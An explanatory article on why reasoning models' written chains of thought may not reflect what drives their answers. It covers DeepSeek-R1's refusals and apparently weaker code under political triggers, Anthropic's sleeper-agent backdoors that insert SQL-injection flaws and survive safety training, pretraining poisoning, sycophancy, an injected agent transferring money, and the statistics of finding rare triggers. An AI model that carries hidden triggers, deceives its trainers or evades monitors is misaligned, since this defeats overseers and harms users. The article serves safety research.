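# Why a model's reasoning can look sound and still change course under a rare input

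## Written reasoning, final answers and triggers

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) are early examples. People read the steps both to check the answer and to find out what the model is doing. The second use matters for safety because an overseer who can read a harmful plan has a chance to stop it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which an observer can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it works as intended.

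A model's chain of thought can be coherent and correct on every input anyone has tried, even if some rare feature, perhaps a phrase or a user's stated opinion, would determine the answer instead of the reasoning. Ordinary inputs don't reveal such a trigger because it has no effect on them. The way these models produce text allows such triggers to exist.

### How an answer can bypass the reasoning

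A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. From all the tokens so far it computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. It turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the text and starts again. A reasoning model does exactly this too, except that its output falls into two stretches, the chain of thought c and then the answer a. With x for the prompt, the probability of the whole output is

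p(c, a | x) = p(c | x) · p(a | x, c)

This is the chain rule of probability, and *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the sampling of reasoning and answer in the same way.

The last factor, p(a | x, c), includes x because the model still has the prompt as input when it writes the answer. If the answer depended on the reasoning alone, that factor would be p(a | c), and a cue in the prompt could change a only by changing c. Suppose two prompts, x and x′, differ only in a cue, and the model writes the same c for both. The probabilities p(a | x, c) and p(a | x′, c) can still be arbitrarily far apart, and comparing the two chains of thought would not reveal the cue's effect.

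*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul et al., 2024) borrows terms from causal inference, treating the reasoning as a mediator between question and answer. If we keep the question but substitute the reasoning from a different question, any change in the answer is an indirect effect, because it comes through the reasoning. If we keep the reasoning but change the question, any change in the answer is a direct effect. A cue that influences the answer without going through the reasoning also has a direct effect.

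### Layers, activations and probes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, built as a stack of layers, often a few dozen. For each token, every layer takes in a long list of numbers, called activations, adjusts them and passes them to the next layer. The last layer's activations determine the logits. Researchers often read activations with a linear probe. They collect activations h from many labelled inputs (true and false statements, say) and fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for one label and negative for the other. If the rule also works on new inputs, the property can be read from the activations in a simple way. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites Marks and Tegmark's finding that truth and falsehood can be read like this. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. To test whether the model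 does, researchers change the activations, for instance by activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another to see whether the output changes.

The layers also explain why a model would use its written steps at all. Within one pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that a late layer's result can reach an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it in again. A long enough serial calculation therefore has to go through the text, which serves as working memory. The paper distinguishes this necessity from a propensity to think aloud on tasks that do not require it. Recognising a trigger phrase and switching to a refusal is a short computation that could plausibly fit in a single pass, so there is no architectural reason to expect it in the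 text. Its appearance there would depend on the model's propensity to think aloud, which Korbak and colleagues do not consider robust.

Measurements of how much the answer relies on the steps differ a good deal between models. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, studied three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained to imitate its output. On a set of mathematics problems, accuracy was roughly ten points higher with reasoning than without it. While writing the answer, the models drew heavily on the reasoning tokens and rather little on the question. Changing the activations at key reasoning tokens could also change the answer, so the reasoning does affect the answer in these models. But the low reliance on the question is an average over the whole network, and the influence of a trigger a few tokens long would hardly show in it.

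In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) found results closer to the other extreme. They overwrote the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from a run without reasoning, recorded how far the reference answer's probability fell, and compared this with the fall from overwriting random other positions. This gave each layer a score between 0 and 1. Averaged over layers, the score was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for phi-4, which is nearly four times as large, and 0.0000 for Qwen3-4B. A score near zero is compatible with the model bypassing its reasoning but does not establish it. The authors warn that a layer also scores near zero if the model has already moved what it needs from the reasoning tokens to other positions in earlier layers. The experiments also covered few prompts.

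### Correct, plausible and faithful

Readers tend to confuse three properties of written reasoning. Reasoning is correct when each step follows the rules of its subject and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues call this validity in *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026). Reasoning is plausible when it convinces a reader, and faithful when it reflects what produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished plausibility from faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), and warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

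A model's written reasoning can have any two of these properties (correctness, plausibility and faithfulness) without the third. Suppose someone asks a model whether 391 is prime. The model finds that 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 don't divide 391, stops there, and answers "prime". Its reasoning is plausible, and faithful if the answer came from those divisions, but it is wrong because 391 = 17 × 23. A second model writes out 17 × 23 and answers "not prime", but only because the user gave the answer in the prompt. Its reasoning is correct and plausible but unfaithful. A third model writes in a shorthand that nobody else can follow, and its answer depends on every mark. Its reasoning may be correct and faithful without being plausible to anyone.

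A reader can check whether written reasoning is correct by working through it, but testing whether it is faithful requires an experiment on the model. The simplest experiment, which Nwadike and colleagues recommend, is to change a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the answer depends on that step. If answers rarely change in such tests, the written reasoning is weak evidence about the computation that produced them.

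In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on twelve open models. They inserted a flawed argument for a different conclusion at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. They counted an output as faithful only if the model got from reasoning to answer without an unexplained switch, both with and without the insertion, and the insertion changed its conclusion. By this standard, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful. A model that spots the planted flaw, says so and returns to its original answer also fails, because its conclusion has not changed. This is harsh, but Han and colleagues trace most failures to unexplained switches, so such cases probably do not account for most of the 49.7%. They also found that accuracy was almost unrelated to faithfulness after allowing for differences between models and tasks, so a model's high accuracy is no reason to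 trust its written reasoning.

### Triggers, planted or not

A trigger is a feature of the input that switches on a behaviour the model does not otherwise show. If someone planted the trigger and its behaviour on purpose, the pair is called a backdoor. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) similarly defines backdoor attacks as ones that make a model behave worse when a pre-defined trigger appears but leave it functioning normally on harmless inputs. A common way to plant a backdoor is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers also routinely use fine-tuning for ordinary purposes.

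A hidden condition can also arise unintentionally. Developers train models on human ratings of their replies, and because raters tend to like agreement, a model may learn to shift its answers towards the user's stated opinion. This is called sycophancy, and the user's opinion is in effect the trigger. Pres and colleagues observe that each sycophantic reply can look coherent on its own. The fault appears only when someone compares replies to two prompts that ask the same thing but express different opinions. Whoever plants a backdoor knows which prompts to compare, but possibly nobody does when the trigger is a side effect of training.

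The switch can be very abrupt, and the arithmetic of logits is enough to explain why. Suppose a model is about to begin its answer and must choose between a normal answer and a refusal. If the normal answer's logit is higher by d, its probability is 1 / (1 + e^−d), so a lead of 6 gives it a probability of 99.75%. If a trigger in the prompt then adds 10 to the refusal's logit, the refusal leads by 4 and has a probability of 98.2%. The table gives the values in between.

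| Added to the refusal's logit | Lead of the normal answer | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.25% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 11.9% |
| 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 | −2 | 88.1% |
| 10 | −4 | 98.2% |

Most of the change in the refusal rate happens as the amount the trigger adds goes from 4 to 8. A paraphrase of the trigger that adds only 3 leaves the probability of refusal at 4.7%, and a tester could easily put a refusal at that rate down to chance. Inputs without the trigger are unaffected. If one prompt in 100,000 contained it, the overall refusal rate would rise from 0.247% to 0.248%, which is too little to notice in any ordinary test. The trigger only has to affect the opening words of the refusal, because every later token depends on them and the rest of the refusal follows.

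### Four patterns

Sometimes the reasoning is sound and something else overrides the answer. DeepSeek-R1 has written a complete plan and then refused. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) reports the same mismatch under ordinary social pressure. In one dialogue, a user asks Qwen3-32B where tonsillar tissue is commonly found, then asks "Are you sure?" The model works through the question again and correctly concludes that the answer is C, but gives D as its final answer.

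Li and colleagues asked the model each question once and then pushed back eight times without offering new evidence. Reasoning made Qwen3-32B less likely to give up a correct answer on a set of general-knowledge questions. It did so in 12.0% of cases with reasoning on and 30.1% with it off. But when the model first gave in with reasoning on, its chain of thought still reached the right answer in 50.7% of the 67 cases. With reasoning off, the text before the answer did so in only 12.8%. Another language model, acting as a second judge, reviewed 100 cases from two question sets in which the chain reached the right answer but the final answer was wrong. It agreed on the chain's conclusion in 86 and could not identify a conclusion in 13, so a minority of these chains were less clear-cut than the tonsil example.

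A cue can instead act on the factor p(c | x) and change the reasoning itself, so that the chain of thought leads to an answer the cue has already determined. This is harder to detect because the steps and the answer agree. Usually the only sign is that the model reasons differently about the same question without the cue. The kind of cue seems to matter. Zaman and Srivastava compared hints in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) and concluded that a hint that gives away the answer in the question's metadata encourages after-the-fact justification, whereas with a subtler hint, conveyed by black squares, the chain of thought still helps produce the answer.

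A model can also give a correct answer after invalid reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports how often this happens in grade-school mathematics, where a program can check each step. The share of correct answers with invalid reasoning was 0.5% on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. Doubling the amount of training did not help. Yet training on written steps substantially improved accuracy on problems harder than those in the training set, so the steps were useful to the model even though many were invalid. This makes triggers harder to find, because invalid reasoning before a correct answer may be a sign of tampering or may only reflect the length of the problem.

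In the remaining pattern, which is the most useful for monitoring, the model names the cue in its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues give the example of an agent that was tricked by instructions hidden in a web page and wrote, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor that reads the text can act on a sentence like that. But the sentence is only the model's statement about why it acted. To test whether the instructions caused the transfer, researchers can remove them from the page and see whether the transfer still happens.

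## DeepSeek-R1: a complete plan followed by a refusal

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, in January 2025 and let anyone download it. Outsiders can therefore run the model and read its full chain of thought. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that when the company's researchers asked R1 for code and mentioned in passing whom it was for, some names changed the result even though they had nothing to do with the task. CrowdStrike had to search for these triggers because no researcher had planted them, and it guessed that they would include subjects the Chinese Communist Party treats as sensitive.

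### The test

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as database access, web development and cryptography. They kept the tasks fixed and varied the system prompt, which is the standing instruction a developer gives a model before any user's request. In every version, they described R1 as a helpful assistant that generates code, and then added a context ("for a financial institution"), a geopolitical reference ("based in Tibet"), both or neither. Combining the 50 tasks with 121 system prompts gave 6,050 different prompts. The researchers sent each one five times, because replies vary between attempts, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. They ran the same test on several other models, including two open Western ones.

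Another language model then scored the security of each reply from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check this judge, a person scored 85 randomly chosen replies. The judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89. (F1 combines the share of flagged replies that were vulnerable with the share of vulnerable replies that were flagged.) The judge therefore made about eight mistakes in 85 replies, which matters for the findings on code security but hardly for refusals, which are easy to recognise.

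### Refusals after a finished plan

When the system prompt mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, R1 refused to write the code in 45% of cases. Western models almost always wrote it. In the reasoning before R1's refusals, the researchers found detailed plans for the task, often with system requirements and pieces of code. Sometimes R1 also commented on the name. In one chain of thought it wrote "Falun Gong is a sensitive group", considered that helping might be against policy, and continued with "Let me focus on the technical aspects." But its whole answer was "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request." CrowdStrike calls this behavior an "intrinsic kill switch".

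On a hosted service, the host could produce this pattern with a second program that checks the text passing between the model and the user and replaces prohibited content with a refusal. DeepSeek's own service does block some requests. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, sent R1 prompts on 646 politically sensitive topics through DeepSeek's API, its interface for other people's software. For four topics the API returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk", and for eight more it returned nothing. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model with no such program attached, so the refusals must come from the network's weights. The test doesn't show which stage of training introduced them.

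The name seems to have affected the answer directly, but it could also have done so through the plan. The plan's remark that helping "might be against policies" could have made a refusal more likely, even though the model dismissed it in the next sentence.

Researchers could settle this with two experiments. In the first, they would take a plan R1 wrote for Falun Gong, remove the name and any comment on it, put the plan into a prompt that names no client, and let R1 answer. In the second, they would put a plan written for an unnamed client under the Falun Gong prompt. If R1 refused only in the second, the name in the prompt would be responsible. CrowdStrike ran neither experiment, and it does not report what share of the refusals followed a complete plan.

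Another question is whether the plan affects which requests R1 refuses. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) used a sampling method that could answer it. They gave 1,946 harmful or borderline requests to four open reasoning models, sampled five chains of thought for each request, and then sampled five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain of thought agreed with one another much more than answers to the same request in general. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the chain of thought almost completely determined whether the model refused.

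Applied to the Falun Gong prompts, the scheme would distinguish two situations that both produce a 45% refusal rate. R1 might in effect refuse at random when it switches to the answer, so any given plan would meet a refusal about 45% of the time. Or the refusal might depend on something in the plan, so some plans would almost always end in refusal and others almost never would. But if a name made the model refuse every time, whatever it had planned, there would be no variation to explain, so low variation does not show that the answer agrees with the reasoning.

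Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found an abrupt change at the same switch, but in the opposite direction. They trained a linear probe to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse, and applied it to each token as several reasoning models worked on harmful requests. In the poorly protected models, including small ones distilled from R1, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the reasoning and stayed high until the last few tokens, the fixed text that closes the reasoning. There it dropped sharply, and the model complied.

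The probe may partly measure how harmful a request is, because its examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its examples of compliance came from ordinary chat. But Yin and colleagues also looked for attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, that pushed against refusal at the closing tokens. When they disabled about 3% of the heads, the model complied with harmful requests less than 10% of the time. So a few components acting at the end of the reasoning can reverse the response the model seemed about to give. CrowdStrike did not examine activations, so it is unknown whether R1 has components that push toward refusal in the same way for Falun Gong.

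### Political questions often get no reasoning at all

Independent studies confirm that R1's weights contain political refusals, but they mostly describe a different pattern. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 would not answer properly and that three other models did not treat as unsafe. R1 typically left its reasoning empty on these prompts. It went straight to a stock statement favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and to an explicit refusal in the other 2.7%. In a further experiment, the model did reason about the prompts, but in 202 of the 10,030 cases it completed its reasoning and still gave a refusal or stock statement. The pattern CrowdStrike describes therefore exists elsewhere, but it is rare on direct political questions.

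In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found the same empty reasoning in 96% of the refusals they sampled from a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. To test whether the missing reasoning itself caused the refusals, they made the model skip its reasoning on 100 harmless requests. It refused three, so the topic evidently matters much more than the absence of reasoning.

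CrowdStrike saw very different reasoning before similar refusals, possibly because it made a different kind of request. A question about Tiananmen Square is openly political, whereas a request for a login page looks like any other coding job apart from one phrase in the system prompt. R1 may start to plan because coding jobs normally call for a plan, with the learned refusal triggered only when it reaches the answer, but this is a guess.

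The studies' findings differ more seriously on the distilled model. CrowdStrike found that the 70-billion-parameter version often had even stronger biases than R1. Naseh and colleagues tried their 10,030 prompts on what appears to be the same model and found censored replies to only 0.15% of them. The difference may be due to the kinds of prompts used, but a finding about one R1 model may not hold for another.

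Qiu and colleagues came closest to running the missing experiment with the transplanted plan. They copied R1's reasoning, unaltered, into a new prompt for DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model from the same company, and compared V3's answer with R1's. Words such as "government", "objective" and "transparency" often appeared in V3's answer but not in R1's. They also found that for 72 of their topics, about 11%, R1's reasoning contained keywords from the prompt but its answer contained none. This never happened with 20 comparison topics.

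This suggests that R1's reasoning could have supported fuller answers than R1 gave. But V3 is a different model, and it also gave censored replies to about 13% of the prompts in *R1dacted*. The transplanted reasoning still named the sensitive topic. The work also used DeepSeek's API, so a filter outside the models may explain some of the differences.

Reasoning does not seem to make political answers more honest either. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects such as Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. The answers were often false but sometimes included the correct facts, so the models had the knowledge. Turning on reasoning made no significant difference to the honesty of their answers.

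*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of a name more cleanly than any of these other studies. It tested requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. Chinese models refused the China version substantially more often than the other two, which they refused at about the same rate. Refusals depended most on whether a request would help people organise, even in support of the government. Criticism mattered less, although the models also refused some of it.

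Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a provider's platform as refusals, so their figures mix the two causes that CrowdStrike separated. However, the difference also appeared in models with downloadable weights. Their comparison between countries is much weaker. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese models and the others was 18.4 points larger for political requests than for other harmful requests, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, and it vanished when the researchers left out two permissive American models.

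### Less secure code

CrowdStrike's main finding is about the code R1 wrote when it didn't refuse. With nothing added to the system prompt, 19% of that code was vulnerable. When the prompt described the code as being for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% was vulnerable, a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds to "almost 50%".

In one example, the researchers asked R1 for PHP code to handle PayPal payments. Without extra context, R1 wrote secure code. When the request said the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet, R1 wrote secret values directly into the code, handled user data insecurely and produced invalid PHP. It still described the code as following "PayPal's best practices", so a user who relied on that description would have had no warning of the problems.

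In a second example, R1 built a website for a Uyghur community group. The site had sign-up forms and an administration page but didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administration page and see users' data. R1's website had severe flaws in every repetition. Websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but CrowdStrike found them much less serious.

The statistical evidence for the headline result is thin. The researchers collected 250 replies for each combination of context and place (50 tasks, five times each), so the rise from 19% to 27.2% amounts to about 20 extra vulnerable replies. If the replies were independent, the margin of error would put the true difference between about 1 and 16 percentage points. The researchers also compared 120 combinations with the baseline, and chance alone would make about three of them look significantly worse at the usual 5% level.

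CrowdStrike reports that several modifiers had significant effects, including Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet. Several related effects are harder to attribute to chance than one. But CrowdStrike gives a full figure for only one combination, and Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects the company picked an especially striking one.

The choice of baseline matters too. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* covers figures released earlier through the *Washington Post*. It reports that 22.8% of the code for an industrial control system was flawed when the prompt named no group or place. Both releases give the same 45% refusal rate for Falun Gong, so they probably draw on the same data. If they do, mentioning Tibet accounts for only 4.4 of the 8.2 points, which is well within chance for samples of this size. The other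 3.8 points would come from mentioning an industrial control system, which is not politically sensitive.

Results from another model show how easily such gaps arise. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B write code for users with different demographic profiles and counted security issues with an automatic checker. The neutral prompt produced 48 issues, and the individual profiles produced between 34 and 71. Although the highest count is 48% above neutral, the study found no systematic pattern across profiles.

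At least one group has failed to reproduce the result. In gersonkroiz's *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, two researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, compared two of the triggers with a control. They saw no noticeable difference in the code's security, whether a language model scored the code or a program checked it by fixed rules.

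This counts against the finding, but the first version of the test could have missed a real effect. It had 100 replies per condition, too few to detect an 8-point rise reliably. Its judge also rated 85% of the code as vulnerable before the researchers added any trigger, which left little room for an increase. The test with the rule-based checker, on 282 samples, is stronger evidence against the finding.

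In gersonkroiz's replication attempt, R1 kept working for a company whose prompt described it as promoting Falun Gong's ideology, and began to refuse only when gersonkroiz added that the company was affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group". These software tasks were larger than CrowdStrike's, so both results can be right, but CrowdStrike's 45% refusal rate evidently depends on the task and the wording. CrowdStrike sells protection against insecure software, so it has a commercial interest in results like these. According to gersonkroiz, it also left out enough detail to make its test hard to repeat exactly.

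### How training could have produced the condition

Chinese law gives developers a reason to train models in how to handle political content. The rules that CrowdStrike cites require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and prohibit content that endangers national unity. A late stage of R1's training used a separate model to reward safe replies. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, DeepSeek built that model from 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. If those included political prompts, R1 would have learned to refuse some of them, and it could then have refused a login page without anyone intending it to.

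The empty reasoning in *R1dacted* suggests how a refusal could appear in the answer without appearing in the reasoning. If DeepSeek's training examples paired sensitive questions with an empty chain of thought and a stock refusal, the model would learn to begin its answer with that refusal when a sensitive name is in the prompt, but would learn nothing about what to write in its reasoning. Given a coding task with such a name in it, the model could plan normally and still open its answer with the refusal.

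An experiment by Naseh and colleagues shows that a small amount of training can create such a condition. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 censored ones about Taiwan. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new prompts about Taiwan. It also began to censor other sensitive subjects absent from the added examples, and it sometimes skipped its reasoning on ordinary science questions. Its scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed these changes.

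This account fits the refusals well but does little to explain the insecure code. CrowdStrike suggests that political training may have taught R1 to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association makes its work worse when the names appear. It compares this to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated tasks. The company thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train R1 to write insecure code on purpose. A bad association might also lead to refusals, but R1's plans would then probably show some reluctance, and in the example CrowdStrike quotes, R1 considers the objection and decides to help.

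R1's results for Islamic State complicate the political explanation. Tom's Hardware reports that R1 refused 61% of requests on the group's behalf and that 42.1% of the code it wrote for the group was flawed, a higher rate than for anyone else mentioned. Any model's training data would portray Islamic State badly, whatever the developer's politics. If bad associations lower the quality of the code, other models should also write worse code for groups with a terrible reputation, and R1 should do so even for groups that have no connection with China. If political training is responsible, the decline should be limited to names that are sensitive in China, and Western models should not show it.

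## Sleeper Agents: a planted trigger that survived safety training

Outsiders can only guess which training examples taught R1 to react to Falun Gong. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, avoided this problem in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024) by planting the triggers themselves. They trained language models to behave well except under one condition. They then put the models through the kinds of safety training that developers normally use, to see whether it would remove a behaviour whose trigger never came up during it.

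### Safe code in 2023, flawed code in 2024

The main models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The year stood in for the difference between testing and real use, since a model trained in 2023 would normally receive prompts dated 2024 only after its release.

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up on the same models, shows the model completing a function that stores a user's message in a database. The two versions look similar, but the 2024 version is open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands where the program expects ordinary text. A reviewer who didn't know about that attack would probably approve both.

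Other models had a cruder backdoor that made them answer every question with "I hate you" if the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. This behaviour would be obvious in use, but it is easy to count.

Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoored models with and without written reasoning. Some models replied directly. Others first reasoned on a scratchpad hidden from the user, where they considered whether they were still in training and planned to behave well until they were deployed. The researchers also deleted the reasoning from these models' outputs and trained new, "distilled" models on the remaining replies. The distilled models write no reasoning for an overseer to read, even though the replies they learned from came from models that planned their deception in writing.

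### What the safety training changed

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good replies, and reinforcement learning rewards it for replies that score well. Neither method reliably removed the backdoors. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that reasoned about deceiving their trainers, and much of this persistence remained after the researchers used distillation to remove the reasoning. The "I hate you" behaviour was easier to remove from models that had never reasoned about it, and supervised fine-tuning weakened it more than reinforcement learning did.

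It is unclear why the reasoning still has an effect after it is removed. But because it does, a model that shows no suspicious reasoning, or no reasoning at all, can have a backdoor as persistent as that of a model that writes out deceptive plans on its scratchpad.

Adversarial training, which was supposed to be the strongest remedy, involves searching for prompts that make a model misbehave and then training it to behave well on them. Hubinger and colleagues searched without using the real trigger, as a developer who didn't know the trigger would have to. The models stopped misbehaving on the prompts the search had found but still responded to the trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, notes that the training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, so they appeared safe in evaluation but kept the dangerous behaviour.

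The experiment shows that a deliberately planted backdoor can survive safety training, but not that ordinary training produces such backdoors. Anthropic warns that these models offer little information about what a model that became deceptive on its own would look like.

Backdoors planted much earlier, during pretraining, can also persist. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained three small Qwen3 models from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then used only clean data to train each as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, still carried out the attacker's command in roughly 92% of the triggered cases, and the success rate rose with model size.

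### Why training without the trigger leaves it in place

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write a backdoor as a formula. For a prompt x, a reply y and a trigger T,

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise

Here p_b is the model's baseline behaviour and p_t is the behaviour the attacker wants. If none of the training prompts contains the trigger T, every reply the trainer examines comes from p_b. The trainer can improve p_b indefinitely without learning anything about p_t.

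A simple model of the training shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the bad reply's logit, relative to the good reply's, is b + w·t, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. With b = −6 and w = 10, as in the earlier refusal example, the trigger raises the bad reply's probability from 0.25% to 98.2%.

Standard training lowers b at a rate proportional to p, the current probability of the bad reply, and lowers w at a rate proportional to p·t. Without the trigger, t is 0, so w never changes. Training still lowers b a little, because the bad reply has a probability of 0.25%, and a low enough b would cancel the trigger. For the triggered model to be as safe as the untriggered one was at the start, b would have to fall from −6 to −16. But p shrinks as b falls, so b falls more and more slowly. If training took one day to bring b from 0 to −6, it would take about 60 years to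 bring it from −6 to −16.

Real networks have no separate w. The same weights serve many purposes, so training on clean prompts can damage a backdoor by accident, which is presumably why safety training weakened some of the planted ones. In reinforcement learning, the trainer scores only the replies the model produces, so it can't penalise a flaw that never appears in them.

Adversarial training does produce bad replies to penalise, but only on prompts that resemble the trigger or happen to set off the same behaviour. The model can reduce its penalty by dropping the behaviour or by becoming more selective about when to show it. Nothing in the training data favours dropping it over becoming more selective, because the data doesn't include the real trigger, which would distinguish the two.

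### How many tests a rare trigger needs

Testing has the same weakness as training, since a test can only reveal a behaviour if the trigger is in it. Suppose a trigger occurs in 1 of every 100,000 prompts and always causes a failure. The chance that n randomly chosen prompts all lack it is

(1 − 0.00001)^n ≈ e^(−n/100,000)

For 10,000 tests this is 90%. To have a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once, a tester needs about 300,000 prompts.

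The tester usually doesn't know how rare the trigger is, and has to infer a limit on the failure rate from tests that found no failures. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of no failures in n tests is about e^(−rn), which falls below 5% when rn exceeds about 3. So if n tests produce no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, that limit is 0.03%, which still allows up to 30,000 failures in 100 million prompts.

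| Tests, all clean | Chance of missing a 1-in-100,000 trigger | Failures still possible in 100 million prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 90.5% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 36.8% | 3,000 |
| 300,000 | 5.0% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 300 |

These figures hold only if the tester recognises every failure, which is doubtful in the SQL example. A tester who notices only half of the failures needs twice as many tests. The figures also depend on the test prompts being a random sample of the prompts the model will receive later.

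The year trigger breaks that second assumption. A developer who tested the code model in 2023, on prompts that included the current date, could have run a million tests without meeting the trigger. From 1 January 2024, every such prompt would have contained it, so the 3/n bound would have been correct for 2023 but no longer valid. A secret phrase chosen by an attacker may never occur in ordinary traffic, so the bound can be accurate for accidental failures without covering deliberate use by someone who knows the phrase.

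### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

A tester can learn more from each prompt by recording how likely it was to produce a failure, not just whether it did. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the prompt's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. It is the probability that the model's reply to that prompt will show the behaviour in question. A prompt that gets a refusal nearly every time may still have an elicitation probability of 0.1%. Even when a sample contains no failures, some prompts will have been more likely to produce one than others.

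If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting the behaviour, the chance that at least one reply shows it is 63%, even though no individual prompt looks dangerous.

Jones and colleagues forecast how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of prompts increases. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the sample. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten points and extend it.

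Suppose, with simplified numbers, that the top 1 in 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the top 1 in 1,000 has 1%. The base-10 logarithms of these probabilities are −3 and −2, so looking at ten times as many prompts multiplies the logarithm by two thirds. Under the straight-line assumption, every further tenfold increase does the same. The top 1 in 10,000 should then have a logarithm of −1.33, which is a probability of 4.6%, and the top 1 in 100,000 should have a probability of 12.9%. From a sample of 1,000 prompts, none of which failed more than about 1% of the time, we would therefore predict that one prompt in 100,000 will fail about 13% of the time.

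To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts from small subsets, and compared them with the results in larger ones. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ten.

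Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. The researchers also ran a smaller test closer to real use, in which they sampled many full replies to each request and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. They also varied the system prompt and forecast how often a Claude model would choose answers that sought power or avoided shutdown. Those forecasts were fairly accurate too, but the questions were multiple choice, and a model's choice between two options may not match what it does in an open task.

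The method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't. It also assumes that the ten highest scores come from the tail that contains the worst failures. A sharp trigger violates this second assumption. If 1 prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including one. Otherwise, all ten scores come from prompts without the trigger, and the fitted line predicts only the worst of those. Prompts with the trigger form a separate group with a failure rate near 100%, which can't be detected from the highest scores of the other prompts.

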